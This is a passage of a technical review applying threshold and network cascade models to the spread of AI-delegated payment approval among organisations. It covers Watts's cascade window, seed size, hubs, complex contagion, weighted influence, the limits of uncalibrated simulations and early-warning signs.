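Dodds (2017), in *A simple person's approach to understanding the contagion condition for spreading processes*, derives the condition for a global cascade by following a link from an organisation that has just delegated to one that hasn't, and calculating how many more such links it produces on average.

The organisation at the far end of a link tends to have more neighbours than one picked at random from the population. An organisation with ten neighbours is at the end of ten links, so it is ten times as likely to be reached this way as an organisation with one neighbour. The chance that the far organisation has degree k is therefore k p_k / z.

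It delegates only if it is vulnerable. Let ρ_k be the share of organisations with degree k that are vulnerable. This is F(1/k), the share with a threshold of 1/k or less. If the organisation does delegate, it exposes all its neighbours except the one that influenced it, which adds k − 1 new links. Multiplying these quantities and adding up over every possible degree gives what Dodds calls the gain ratio, written g here:

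g = Σ (k p_k / z) × ρ_k × (k − 1).

If g is below 1, each generation of newly exposed links is on average smaller than the one before, and the cascade dies out. If g is above 1, the number can grow from generation to generation, as cases do early in an epidemic. Multiplying both sides of g > 1 by z gives Watts's cascade condition:

Σ k(k − 1) ρ_k p_k > z.

Watts reached this result less directly, by calculating the average size of a cluster of vulnerable nodes and finding the point at which it becomes infinite. Dodds, Harris and Payne (2011), in *Direct, physically-motivated derivation of the contagion condition for spreading processes*, show that following links gives the same answer, and they extend it to networks in which influence runs one way.

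If every organisation has a threshold of 0.18 and exactly five neighbours, all of them are vulnerable and g is 4. If every organisation has six neighbours instead, one delegator makes up only 17 per cent of an organisation's neighbours, so none is vulnerable and g is 0.

In a mixed population the change is less sudden, but the same conflict remains. The factor k(k − 1) rises with degree because a well-connected organisation can pass delegation on to many others, while ρ_k falls because any one neighbour has little influence on such an organisation. The condition therefore usually holds only over a middle range of mean degrees, called the cascade window, or not at all.

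### The window at a threshold of 0.18

In Watts's main example, every organisation has a threshold of 0.18 and every pair has the same chance of being linked. Degrees then follow the Poisson distribution p_k = e^(−z) z^k / k!. Organisations with up to five neighbours are vulnerable, so ρ_k is 1 for k ≤ 5 and 0 for k > 5.

For a Poisson distribution, k(k − 1)p_k equals z² p_(k−2). Adding this up for degrees from 2 to 5 gives z² times the probability that a Poisson variable with mean z is at most 3. Dividing by z turns the cascade condition into

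z × P(Poisson(z) ≤ 3) > 1.

At a mean degree of z = 1, the left-hand side is 0.98, just below the 1 needed for a cascade. It passes 1 when z is about 1.02, peaks at 1.94 when z is about 3, and drops below 1 again when z is about 5.76. So with this threshold, a single seed can set off a global cascade if organisations observe between about 1.0 and 5.8 others on average.

Cascades stop at the upper end of the window, even though 48 per cent of organisations are still vulnerable, because links lead mostly to well-connected organisations. Only about 32 per cent of links lead to a vulnerable organisation, and a vulnerable organisation reached through a link has about 3.1 other neighbours on average. Multiplying the two gives 1, the point at which a cascade can only just sustain itself.

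Watts compared the theory with simulations of networks of 10,000 nodes, switching on one random node in each. The simulated window was very close to the predicted one, and he attributed the difference to the finite size of the networks. Whitney (2009), in *A Dynamic Model Of Cascades On Random Networks With A Threshold Rule*, examined many simulations closely and found how cascades start beyond the upper edge of the window. The seed happens to be connected to a small vulnerable cluster, and the whole cluster delegates. Two of its members share a stable neighbour, which delegates too because it now has two delegating neighbours. If that neighbour is also connected to another small cluster, the cascade spreads to that cluster. Whitney saw this in networks of 2,500 to 36,000 nodes. The theory assumes an infinite network, in which two members of a small cluster almost never share a neighbour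 like this.

The theory is only a rough guide for the 100 organisations in the earlier examples. With a mean degree of 5, any two of them have about a 5 per cent chance of being linked. A seed's five neighbours form ten pairs, so there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one pair is linked. If a pair is linked, the argument about single delegating neighbours fails for that pair. In an industry of 10,000 organisations with the same mean degree, the chance of at least one linked pair would be about 0.5 per cent.

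### How often cascades happen and how far they go

Inside the cascade window, risk depends mainly on how often a seed starts a cascade and how many organisations follow when it does. Watts found that different parts of the network determine the frequency and the size of cascades.

A seed sets off a global cascade if it belongs to the large vulnerable cluster or has a neighbour in it. The seed delegates regardless of its own threshold, so it may be a big, cautious organisation that no single neighbour could have persuaded. Watts called the cluster together with all the stable nodes next to it the extended vulnerable cluster. In his simulations, the extended cluster's share of the population closely approximated the share of seeds that set off global cascades.

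He estimated the size of the extended cluster numerically. Harris, Payne and Dodds (2011), in *Direct computation of contagion triggering probabilities for generalized and bipartite random networks*, later gave a formula. Let q be the chance that a link leading out of a delegating organisation starts a global cascade. For this to happen, the organisation at the far end must be vulnerable and at least one of its k − 1 onward links must also succeed, so

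q = Σ (k p_k / z) × ρ_k × [1 − (1 − q)^(k−1)].

A seed with k neighbours then triggers a global cascade with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k, and averaging this over all degrees gives the overall frequency of such cascades. *On Watts' Cascade Model with Random Link Weights* (2012) gives a corresponding result for networks whose links differ in strength, where the frequency depends on how many nodes lead into the giant vulnerable cluster.

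In Watts's simulations, a successful cascade was about as large as the largest connected component, which is the biggest group of organisations, vulnerable or not, in which a chain of links joins every member to every other. The table gives the theoretical values for a threshold of 0.18 in a very large network.

| Mean degree z | Gain ratio g | Vulnerable cluster (% of population) | Seeds that set off a global cascade (%) | Largest connected component (% of population) |
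|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.40 | 54 | 55 | 58.3 |
| 3 | 1.94 | 79 | 87 | 94.0 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 65 | 87 | 98.0 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 37 | 70 | 99.3 |
| 5.5 | 1.11 | 15 | 38 | 99.6 |
| 5.7 | 1.03 | 4 | 11 | 99.7 |
| 6 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | 99.7 |

At a mean degree of 5.7 the vulnerable cluster holds only about 4 per cent of organisations, yet a seed that reaches it can lead nearly every organisation to delegate. Watts found this surprising and offered what he called a plausible explanation. Once the whole cluster has delegated, it acts like a very large seed. Stable organisations then have several delegating neighbours instead of one, so they start to delegate too, and each one that does makes it easier for the next.

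The cascade condition covers only the vulnerable nodes, so the step from 4 per cent to nearly 100 per cent does not follow from it. The review *The structure and function of complex networks* points out that Watts obtained the final sizes by simulation. Lelarge later calculated the size exactly and found that near the sparse edge of the window, the cascade leaves out a good part of the connected component. Large connected groups of adopters and non-adopters can coexist there. Further into the window, the remaining non-adopters form small, scattered groups.

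Cascade size can also vary between seeds in the same network. *Cascades on Networks with Functional Structure* (2025) reports simulations on networks of a million nodes made up of parts with different susceptibility. In one network, with a mean degree of 1.0, about a tenth of the 500 seeds led to a large cascade and about a tenth to one of intermediate size. The usual calculation for the whole network gave only the larger size. An economy in which banks mostly observe banks and manufacturers mostly observe manufacturers might behave like this, with some seeds converting one sector and others converting both.

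In most of the window it takes very few attempts to start a cascade. Lelarge calculates that the average number of random seeds needed is below two for most mean degrees in the window, and that it rises without limit at both edges. At a mean degree of 5.7 the table implies an average of about nine. There is then a 30 per cent chance that ten separate pilots, one after another, all come to nothing. (When several small seeds start at once, *Trend-driven information cascades on random networks* (2015) finds that their number affects how often a global cascade happens but not how large it is.)

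### The sparse edge and the dense edge

Cascades behave quite differently at the two ends of the window. To show this, Watts ran 1,000 trials in networks of 1,000 nodes at each end and recorded the size of every cascade.

At the sparse end, with a mean degree of 1.05, nearly every node is vulnerable, but the shortage of links limits cascades. Lelarge describes the network there as thin and barely branching, almost a line, so one well-connected organisation in the way can stop a cascade. Watts found that cascade sizes followed a power law, meaning that the frequency falls by a fixed proportion each time the size is multiplied by a given factor. His exponent implies that cascades of at least 100 organisations are about a tenth as common as cascades of at least one. Cascades of all sizes occur, up to the limit set by the largest connected component, which holds only about 9 per cent of a very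 large population at this mean degree. The frequency of medium-sized cascades therefore gives some idea of how common large ones are.

At the dense end, links are plentiful and the stability of individual nodes limits cascades. Watts used a mean degree of 6.14, which is slightly beyond the theoretical edge if the threshold was again 0.18. Most cascades soon ran into stable nodes and died out. Of the 1,000 cascades, 999 were small, and their frequency seemed to fall exponentially with size. The other one spread through the entire network.

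An observer who had recorded only the 999 small cascades would have had no reason to expect the large one. A curve fitted to their sizes would have made a cascade of 1,000 organisations seem practically impossible. The observer would have correctly concluded that most pilots spread little, but would have underestimated the worst case. Watts described such systems as "robust-yet-fragile" and added that the shock that finally succeeds looks no different in advance from those that failed.

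That last claim holds only for someone who cannot see the network. A person who knew every link and threshold could list the seeds that touch the large vulnerable cluster. Partial knowledge seems to help only somewhat. In *Ex ante prediction of cascade sizes on networks of agents*, Ormerod and Evans (2011) tried to predict the sizes of simulated cascades before running them. Their regressions explained on average 32 per cent of the variance in size on random networks and 46 per cent on scale-free ones, where a few nodes have very many links.

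The size of successful cascades grows smoothly from zero as the mean degree rises past the sparse edge. As the mean degree approaches the dense edge, successful cascades become rarer but hardly any smaller, until they are no longer possible. In the table, raising the mean degree from 5.7 to 6 reduces their frequency from 11 per cent to zero, while their size stays near 100 per cent right up to the edge. In theory, small cascades might also change in a recognisable way as a population approaches the window from outside, which could serve as a warning sign.

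### Mixed thresholds, mixed degrees and hubs

Watts first gave everyone the same threshold, then drew thresholds from a normal distribution. This widened the cascade window, making cascades possible at higher average thresholds and higher mean degrees. For an average threshold of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the cascade condition puts the window's upper edge at a mean degree of about 7.9, compared with 5.8 when everyone's threshold is 0.18. The review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) also lists mixed thresholds among the factors that make a system less stable.

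Varying the degrees had the opposite effect. When Watts kept the threshold the same for everyone and gave the network a power-law degree distribution, with many poorly connected nodes and a few with very many links, the network was much less vulnerable to random seeds than a Poisson network with the same mean degree. Lelarge calculated that no mean degree allows a global cascade in a Poisson network if the common threshold is above 1/4. In the power-law networks he examined, the limit is 1/9. A threshold of 0.18 therefore allows global cascades over a wide range of mean degrees in Poisson networks but rules them out in those power-law networks.

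Variety in thresholds and variety in degree have opposite effects on cascades, even though a low threshold and a low degree both make a node vulnerable. Watts explains that an organisation with a low threshold can still have many neighbours, which makes it an ideal early adopter, whereas one that is vulnerable because it has few neighbours can influence few others. For example, a fintech company that observes twenty firms and would follow any one of them can then pass delegation on to the other nineteen. A cautious firm with two neighbours might follow one of them just as readily, but it can pass delegation on only to the other.

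Well-connected organisations, or hubs, are less likely to follow their neighbours but more likely to start a cascade. At a mean degree of 1.05 and a threshold of 0.18, the formula from Harris and colleagues gives a seed with six neighbours about a 28 per cent chance of starting a global cascade, compared with about 5 per cent for a seed with one neighbour. At a mean degree of 5.5, the chance is 74 per cent for a seed with fifteen neighbours and 36 per cent for one with five, but only about six in 10,000 organisations in that network have fifteen or more neighbours. Watts concluded that the best-connected nodes are far more likely than average ones to start cascades near the sparse edge, and that ordinary nodes start most cascades near the dense edge because there are many more of them.

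A vendor would therefore gain something by running a pilot at a hub, but what happens afterwards depends on who observes it. Ormerod and Evans read their results as support for a conjecture by Watts and Dodds that large cascades depend on a small mass of easily influenced members. *Degree-targeted cascades in modular, degree-heterogeneous networks* (2020) finds that starting with hubs reduces the number of initial adopters needed but does not help a cascade cross between loosely connected parts of a network. Crossing requires a minimum number of links between the parts, whichever adopters the vendor starts with.

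### Granovetter's model as the limit

As the mean degree rises, everyone eventually observes everyone else, and Watts's model becomes Granovetter's. Dodds uses this limit to compare the effects a very small seed can have in the two models.

If 10,000 organisations all have a threshold of 0.18 and each observes all the others, one delegator is only 0.01 per cent of what each one sees, and nobody follows. Delegation spreads only if some outside cause first brings it to 18 per cent, and then everyone else delegates at once. On a random network with the same thresholds and a mean degree of 3, one delegator is a third of what a typical neighbour sees. According to the table, 87 per cent of seeds set off a global cascade that reaches most of the population.

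Dodds attributes the difference to ignorance. Members who know little about the whole population can mistake one local adopter for a trend. This can also let a cascade spread when it would stall in Granovetter's model. For example, the group with an average threshold of 25 per cent and a standard deviation of 11 stops at an adoption share of 1.7 per cent when everyone observes everyone, but its gain ratio on a random network with a mean degree of 3 is about 1.2. About 1 per cent of its members delegate unprompted, so in a large network some of them would almost certainly set off a global cascade.

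A vanishingly small seed fails in Granovetter's model if nobody delegates unprompted and the slope of F at zero is below 1, as it is whenever all thresholds are above some positive minimum. Dodds shows that the cascade window on random networks must then close at some mean degree. If enough members have thresholds very close to zero, the window may never close, because some members would respond to even one neighbour in a thousand. Seeing only a few neighbours doesn't always help a cascade, either. If everyone has a threshold of 0.3, a single seed can't succeed on a Poisson network of any mean degree.

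Granovetter's equilibria also limit the size of cascades on dense networks. In one of Dodds's examples, with two groups of thresholds, global cascades reach only about half the population, because F has a stable equilibrium at one half. The finding that cascades fill the connected component therefore depends on the thresholds producing no such intermediate equilibrium.

### Observing a few peers or very many

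For delegation, the mean degree is the average number of organisations whose payment policies an organisation knows about and takes into account. This could be very small, because payment controls are not public and a company might learn about a competitor's only through a shared auditor or a new employee. If the mean degree is below about 1, delegation stays within small, isolated groups of companies, however easily they are persuaded.

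Organisations with thresholds around 0.18 are most exposed to cascades when they observe between two and five peers. A seed then sets off a cascade more often than not, and most of the population ends up delegating. When organisations observe somewhat more peers, cascades become rare but no smaller, so a series of pilots that failed to spread would give a regulator little reassurance.

Organisations that observe forty others need eight delegating peers to reach the same threshold, so a single pilot is not enough to make them delegate. When an industry body publishes adoption figures, its members in effect observe many more organisations. In the model, this would protect them against isolated pilots, because a single delegator might be one in a thousand instead of one in four. But all the members would see the same number, and if something else pushed it up to their threshold, they would all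 delegate together. Publication could therefore prevent the kind of cascade Watts describes while leaving the kind Granovetter describes possible.

The threshold represents an organisation's caution. At a mean degree of 5.5, raising everyone's threshold from 0.18 to 0.21 lowers the largest vulnerable degree from five to four, and the gain ratio drops from 1.11 to about 0.49. Raising it from 0.18 to 0.19 changes nothing, because one adopter among five neighbours is still enough. For an organisation that observes few others, a stricter policy matters only if it raises the number of adopters needed to persuade it.

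The basic model leaves out the fact that observation between organisations is often one-sided. Small suppliers, for example, watch a large bank that has never heard of them. Dodds and colleagues adapt the condition to one-way links by replacing k − 1 with the number of organisations that watch the one reached. With Poisson degrees and a threshold of 0.18, the window extends to a mean degree of about 7.5 if the number of others an organisation watches is unrelated to the number that watch it. The organisations that matter most for spreading delegation are then those that watch few others and are watched by many. A market leader that watches only its two main rivals would be vulnerable, and hundreds of firms might see it start delegating.

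Porter and Gleeson (2014) note in *Dynamical Systems on Networks* that random networks have almost no triangles, in which two neighbours of a member are also neighbours of each other, whereas triangles are common in real social networks. According to *Percolation on complex networks* (2021), clustering of this kind makes cascades smaller when the mean degree is high or low, and larger in between.

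The cascade window has an upper edge only if organisations respond to the share of their peers that delegate. A firm may instead respond to the number. If it loses customers to one rival that pays its suppliers the same day, it may delegate too, even though nineteen others still review every payment by hand. If every firm delegated after observing one delegator, all nodes would be vulnerable, and delegation would spread more easily the more links there were, as a highly contagious disease does. The upper edge would disappear, and observing more peers would make an industry less stable at every mean degree. Reputation and norms seem more likely to depend on the share, and competition on the number, so the same trade publication could make cascades less likely in one industry and more likely in another.

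## Simulations that change the models' assumptions

Granovetter and Watts both assume that members follow their thresholds exactly and that everyone a member watches counts equally. Watts also starts each cascade with a single seed, on a network where a member's neighbours rarely watch one another. Organisations deciding about payments probably depart from all of these assumptions. Later researchers have relaxed them one at a time, mostly by simulation. The sudden jumps still occur after most of these changes, but some of the claims about how hard they are to predict no longer hold.

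### Thresholds with a little randomness

Macy and Evtushenko replaced the fixed threshold with a probability. At each step, a member takes part with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L))),

where T is the member's threshold, L is the percentage of the group taking part at the end of the previous step, and m sets how closely behaviour follows the threshold. In most of their simulations m is 0.2. An organisation with a threshold of 25 then has a 50 per cent chance of delegating when 25 per cent of the group has delegated, a 12 per cent chance when 15 per cent has, and a 0.7 per cent chance when nobody has. Members depart from what a fixed threshold would dictate about 3 per cent of the time on average. They can also stop, since each one decides afresh at every step.

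At Granovetter's critical point, with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2, participation took off in only a quarter of groups of 100 when thresholds were fixed. When members' decisions included a random element, almost every group reached full participation within about 25 steps, and the differences between groups nearly disappeared. Macy and Evtushenko call this a paradox, because unpredictable members would be expected to make a group less predictable. A cruder rule, in which members keep a sharp threshold but act against it 3 per cent of the time, gave much the same result.

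This is because, at any one step, an organisation that follows the formula behaves as if it had a fixed threshold of T plus a random error. When m is 0.2, these errors have a standard deviation of about 9.1 percentage points. Combined with the thresholds' own standard deviation of 12.2, this gives a total of √(12.2² + 9.1²), or about 15.2. The randomness therefore moves a large group from the critical point to well above it. The share taking part then rises from zero to about 5, 9, 15, 25, 49 and 95 per cent over the first six steps.

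This agrees with the simulations of groups of 1,000, which reached full participation within 10 steps. (Macy and Evtushenko scaled the thresholds to the size of the group.) With fixed thresholds, groups of 1,000 averaged 26 per cent participation. Groups of 10 gained little from randomness. After 100 steps, the standard deviation of their outcomes was 21 points with randomness and 27 without it. A small group has wider gaps between its members' thresholds and fewer members who might bridge a gap by acting early.

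Randomness also helped only modestly in Granovetter's other example, where thresholds run from 0 to 99 with one missing. Randomness adds a few participants when participation is low and removes a few when it is high, so participation drifts slowly towards the middle instead of reaching the whole group.

### Spontaneous instigation

Randomness has the opposite effect on groups that would otherwise be almost certain to stall, making their outcomes harder to predict. Suppose the average threshold is still 25 but the standard deviation is only 8. With fixed thresholds, fewer than one organisation in a thousand would delegate unprompted, so a group of 100 almost always stays at or near zero. With m at 0.2, the critical standard deviation falls from 12.2 to about 8.4, which puts the same group close to the critical point. Whether delegation spreads then depends on the group's particular thresholds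 and on who acts early by chance.

Macy and Evtushenko call it spontaneous instigation when a member who isn't especially eager to go first does so anyway and others follow. They found a range of averages and standard deviations of thresholds in which it made cascades both more likely and harder to predict. Most of the unpredictability in that range still came from differences in the groups' thresholds, though random behaviour alone produced some of it.

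Both effects occur because randomness lets a cascade happen with a smaller spread of thresholds. Groups at the old critical point are then no longer at risk of stalling, and groups that used to stall are close to a new critical point. Forecasters of delegation would therefore need to know how erratic organisations are as well as how their thresholds are distributed.

In Macy and Evtushenko's simulations with normally distributed thresholds, random behaviour never stopped a cascade that would otherwise have succeeded. They suggest that unexpected successes are more likely to come from individual behaviour, and unexpected failures from the make-up of the group. This seems right for groups with fairly low thresholds, where members who drop out by chance soon rejoin, but it isn't a general law. If 100 organisations have the thresholds 0 to 99 and all have delegated, on average three or four will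 drop out at the next step, and nothing in particular brings the total back to 100.

The result also depends on members drawing a new random error at every step. Lasting quirks, such as a finance director who always distrusts software, are part of an organisation's threshold. Of groups of 100 with fixed thresholds and a standard deviation of 15.2, at least 7 per cent would still stall. Companies also cannot move a payments department in and out of delegation every month. If they could never return to human review, each accidental delegation would be permanent, and Macy and Evtushenko note that everyone would then eventually take part. They allowed members to stop to avoid this trivial outcome, but it may be more realistic for delegation.

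### Larger seeds

Watts's cascade window applies to a single seed. A software vendor might instead sign up a hundred customers at once, which can start a cascade on networks where a single pilot customer almost certainly would not.

*On Watts' Cascade Model with Random Link Weights* gives a way to calculate the effect, because its equations allow any share of the population to adopt at the start. Let q be the chance that a neighbour has delegated without any influence from the organisation in question. The neighbour is either a seed or delegates when enough of its other k − 1 neighbours have done so, each of which has delegated with probability q. The final adoption share comes from starting with q equal to the seed's share of the population and repeating the calculation until q stops changing.

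The table shows the results of this method for a very large random network in which every organisation has a threshold of 0.18. All four mean degrees are above the upper edge of the window for single seeds, about 5.8.

| Mean degree z | Gain ratio g for a single seed | Smallest randomly placed seed that sets off a global cascade, per 10,000 organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.91 | about 2 |
| 7 | 0.57 | about 30 |
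| 8 | 0.34 | about 65 |
| 10 | 0.10 | about 120 |

A seed of little more than 1 per cent raises the upper limit of the cascade window from a mean degree of 5.8 to 10. An organisation with six to eleven neighbours delegates only if at least two of them do, and a scattered seed gives some organisations two such neighbours. Each organisation that follows makes others more likely to delegate. The seed needed for a cascade grows with the mean degree, and approaches 18 per cent when everyone observes everyone.

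The sparse edge does not move in the same way, because below a mean degree of 1 a larger seed reaches more of the small, separate groups but can't connect them. In dense networks, though, failed single pilots are weak evidence of what a large product launch would do. Laboratory experiments with committed minorities test a similar idea on people.

### Behaviours that need several confirming neighbours

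An organisation may want to see two or three peers delegate successfully before it trusts the software with its own payments. Sociologists call the spread of such behaviour complex contagion, as opposed to simple contagion, in which one contact is enough. Harris and Topaz, and Almirall and colleagues, trace the distinction to a 2007 paper by Damon Centola and Michael Macy. Long-range links speed up simple contagion by carrying it to distant parts of the network, but they can be useless for complex contagion because each brings only one example.

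Suppose 1,000 organisations stand in a circle, and each watches the two nearest on either side and delegates once at least two of those four have. If two adjacent organisations delegate, the ones on either side of the pair each see two delegators and follow. Delegation spreads in both directions and reaches everyone after 499 rounds. If each organisation instead watches four others chosen at random, the chance that at least one watches both of the first two is only about 1.2 per cent, so delegation usually stops with those two.

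If one delegating neighbour is enough, delegation reaches everyone within about ten rounds on the random network, compared with about 250 on the circle. So clustering can slow the spread of behaviours that need one example but allow those that need several to spread. For payments, firms that share an auditor or trade body probably form such clusters. Delegation might spread through one cluster and never leave it, unless enough links lead from there to the same outside firms.

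### Firms that copy successful neighbours

Almirall and colleagues simulate 1,000 firms that choose whether to adopt a digital technology. The firms are on a network with a mean degree of 4, their average threshold is 0.70, and each run lasts 100 periods. Each firm's valuation grows by a random amount every period, averaging 15 per cent for traditional firms and 150 per cent for digital ones. Firms close if their valuation falls too low, and new ones replace them. In the basic model, 0.3 per cent of firms are digital at the start, and no firm reverses its adoption.

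The first experiment compares three rules for adoption. Under the first, every traditional firm has the same small chance of adopting in each period. Under the second, a firm adopts when the digital share of all its neighbours reaches its threshold. A threshold of 0.70 means that the firm copies a large majority. Under the third, the firm counts only neighbours with a higher valuation than its own. In this experiment, 1 per cent of firms are digital at the start, 10 per cent have low thresholds, and the network is a circle with every link rewired at random.

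| Rule | Median final adoption (%) | Median periods from 10 to 50 per cent adoption | Runs that count as cascades (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant chance of adopting | 50 | 83 | 0 |
| Copying the majority | 1.2 | never reached 50 per cent | 0 |
| Copying successful neighbours | 90 | 19 | 99 |

Almirall and colleagues conclude that, in the setting they studied, firms go digital because visibly successful firms have done so. The apparent contrast depends a lot on the chosen parameters.

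Watts's cascade condition already predicts that copying the majority won't produce a global cascade. A firm with a threshold of 0.70 follows a single adopting neighbour only if it has no other neighbours, since one out of two is 50 per cent. But a firm with just one neighbour has no one else to pass adoption on to. If every firm has a threshold of 0.70, the gain ratio is therefore zero on any network, and a global cascade requires a ratio above 1.

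The 10 per cent of firms with low thresholds don't change this. Even if all of them would follow a single neighbour, however many neighbours they had, the gain ratio would be at most about 0.4, because a firm reached through a link on this network has about 3.5 to 4 other neighbours on average. This assumes that hardly any of the other firms have thresholds of 0.5 or less. An initial 1 per cent would then grow to at most about 1.7 per cent, and the simulations gave 1.2 per cent. For the gain ratio to exceed 1, at least a quarter of firms would have to follow a single neighbour.

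Copying the majority does produce cascades with different parameters. If every firm had exactly four neighbours and a threshold of 0.25, one digital neighbour would be enough, and the gain ratio would be 3. Almirall and colleagues chose parameters that put copying successful neighbours on the edge of producing cascades, because easier settings produced them too reliably for comparisons. That is a sensible way to study one rule, but it places majority copying far outside the range in which it produces cascades.

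Whether a constant chance of adoption produces a cascade also depends on the rate. Half the firms adopting in 100 periods corresponds to a chance of about 0.7 per cent per period, which is too slow for Almirall and colleagues' definition of a cascade. If the chance were 2.5 per cent, about 92 per cent of firms would adopt. Adoption would rise by about 2.5 percentage points in the first period (the minimum is two) and go from 10 to 50 per cent in about 23 periods (the limit is 45). Such a run would count as a cascade even though no firm had influenced another. Almirall and colleagues varied the cut-offs in their definition and runs with a constant chance never qualified, but the checks reused the same slow runs.

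The experiment shows why copying successful neighbours can work when thresholds are high. A firm with one digital neighbour and three traditional ones sees 25 per cent adoption if it counts them all. If it is currently outperforming the three traditional ones, it counts only the digital neighbour and sees 100 per cent. A firm that is no better or worse than those three has about a one in four chance of currently outperforming them all, and as valuations change, other firms come to outperform their traditional neighbours.

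When Almirall and colleagues required at least two successful digital neighbours, or divided by all neighbours instead of only the better-performing ones, cascades disappeared. At a mean degree of 4, the cascades had therefore depended on firms adopting after a single successful example, which is not complex contagion. With 20 neighbours, a typical adopter had seen about nine successful digital firms, and with 50 about 25. Cascades could then occur even when two examples were required, but only with a larger seed. In networks with 50 neighbours per firm, up to 68 per cent of runs with a seed of at least 0.5 per cent became cascades.

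Cascades occurred in every run with 10 to 50 neighbours and in none with 100 or more. Almirall and colleagues see this as consistent with limits on how many relationships people can follow, but their model doesn't limit a firm's attention. A more likely explanation, which also accounts for Watts's upper edge, is that a firm with more neighbours has more traditional firms ahead of it by chance, so a few digital ones influence it less.

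### How the network, seeds and thresholds interact

In other experiments with the same model, at the basic threshold of 0.70, seeds of three, five and ten firms out of 1,000 led to cascades in 15, 43 and 93 per cent of runs respectively. Seed size therefore matters when firms copy successful firms, as well as when they respond to how many others have adopted, as in the models of Granovetter and Watts.

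Granovetter's point about the spread of thresholds also holds up, with a qualification. When every firm had a threshold of 0.70, 20 per cent of runs became cascades. This rose to 99 per cent when thresholds varied more around the same average, and to 86 per cent when 5 per cent of firms had low thresholds, offset by higher ones elsewhere. But Almirall and colleagues compared these changes with a modest reduction in the average, which altered the distribution much less. When they matched the total size of the changes, lowering everyone's threshold was sometimes the most effective. At the larger of two matched sizes, it produced cascades in every run, compared with 74 per cent for the low-threshold minority. A regulator would need to know both the average and the spread to judge how close an industry was to a cascade.

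The position of the early adopters, or seeds, strongly affected how often cascades occurred. On a partly rewired circle, 47 per cent of runs became cascades when the seeds were random firms, 86 per cent when they were the best-connected firms, and 16 per cent when they formed a single cluster. When one example is enough to persuade a firm, seeds that share neighbours duplicate much of each other's influence. On networks with a few very well-connected firms, however, clustered seeds did better than random ones (63 against 33 per cent). Putting the firms with low thresholds in the best-connected or bridging positions led to cascades in every run, whether or not the seeds were there too.

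The structure of the network also had a sharp effect on cascades. Almirall and colleagues kept the mean degree at 4 and randomly rewired an increasing share of the circle's links. Cascades almost never occurred when up to 20 per cent of links were random, but they occurred in about half of runs at 40 per cent and in 94 per cent of runs when all links were random. Rewiring both shortens the paths between firms and breaks up clusters, and the simulations cannot separate the two effects.

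### Peers with unequal influence

A small manufacturer may care much more about what its largest customer does than what three similar manufacturers do. Harris and Topaz therefore give every pair of members its own weight, and a member acts when the combined weight of its active peers reaches its threshold. Their results are theorems rather than simulations. They concern people drawn into harmful conduct at work, but the mathematics applies to any behaviour that members do not reverse.

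Suppose four peers have weights of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 for an organisation with a threshold of 1.0. The strongest peer can persuade it with the help of any one of the others, but the other three together reach only 0.8. If all four had equal weights of 0.425, for the same total, any three would be enough but no two would. Unequal influence therefore makes the organisation easier to tip for someone who can choose which peers adopt first, but sometimes impossible to tip for someone who can't recruit the strongest peer.

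Some peers may discourage delegation. A competitor's badly managed switch to AI payments, for example, might make others more cautious. Harris and Topaz show that such protective influence doesn't help against the worst possible seed, because that seed leaves those peers out, but it can help when seeds are random.

Harris and Topaz also find a limit on how safe an institution can be if its members need to respond to one another. Suppose every member must be reachable by some group of at most four peers with a combined weight of 0.8. Then each member has some pair of peers with a combined weight of at least 0.4 on it. If a member's remaining threshold is 0.4 or less, no arrangement of relationships can protect it against every pair of seeds. The limit assumes that useful coordination and unwanted imitation use the same channels. An industry body could perhaps separate them, for example by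 sharing fraud alerts without saying which members have delegated.

In a version with two large groups, the outcome depends on how much influence stays within each group. If the groups were isolated, one active member would on average bring in 1.3 others in a susceptible group, perhaps fintech companies, and 0.6 in a more resistant one, perhaps banks. If influence is evenly divided within and between groups, the combined figure is 0.95 and small disturbances die out. Once more than about 65 per cent of influence stays within each group, the combined figure exceeds 1 and small disturbances grow, because links to the banks dilute the fintech companies' influence on one another less. Separation can therefore help a cascade start, even where weak links between groups stop it from spreading further.

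*On Watts' Cascade Model with Random Link Weights* examines unequal influence on random networks with a threshold of 0.18. When links between well-connected members were weaker than average, the window moved from mean degrees of about 1–5.8 to about 1.5–14. Making those links stronger changed little. Random variation in link strength also moved the window towards higher mean degrees, contrary to what Hurd and Gleeson, who ran the study, had expected. The window persisted in every case, but its edges moved far enough that an estimate from the mean degree alone could be badly wrong.

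### What uncalibrated simulations cannot show

None of these models uses thresholds, links or weights taken from real organisations. They can show what would happen if firms behaved in a certain way, but not that firms in any industry behave that way.

The narrow confidence intervals in such work can mislead. Almirall and colleagues report a 98 to 99 per cent range for cascades when firms copy successful neighbours. That range describes how much the result would vary if they ran the same program again, and leaves out the far larger uncertainty about whether real firms have a threshold of 0.70 or four neighbours.

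Reproducing familiar patterns is also weak support for a model. Almirall and colleagues check that theirs can generate slow adoption, sudden takeoff, clustered adoption and sensitivity to visible successes, but many other models could do the same. Their takeoff scenario reached a median of only 30 per cent adoption, and no run met their definition of a cascade. To tell whether an organisation copied the majority or copied successful peers, a researcher would need to know which peers it watched and how they were doing when it decided.

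The tenfold advantage of digital firms is perhaps the biggest obstacle to applying this model to payments. Cascades disappeared when the advantage was 1.5 times, were rare at twice, and became common only at about three to five times. Letting AI approve invoices may save money and time, but it would be surprising if it made a company grow several times as fast as its competitors. The real length of a simulated period is also uncertain. Each period is one cycle of observing others and adjusting, so the climb from 10 to 50 per cent in 19 periods would take less than five years if firms reviewed their policies every quarter and 19 years if they did so annually.

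## What theory says about warning signs

Theory is most useful for judging whether a population has become susceptible to a very large cascade, and much less useful for predicting which event will start one. In both Granovetter's model and Watts's, something measurable changes as the population nears the point where such a cascade becomes possible. The early stages of a cascade can be misleading.

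### Slower recovery in Granovetter's model

As systems approach a tipping point, they often recover more slowly from small disturbances. Researchers call this critical slowing down, and most early-warning methods test for it. It occurs in Granovetter's model under two assumptions. Organisations must be free to return to human review, so that the share delegating in the next round is F(r) whether r has just risen or fallen. Thresholds must also drift slowly enough for the share to stay close to its equilibrium.

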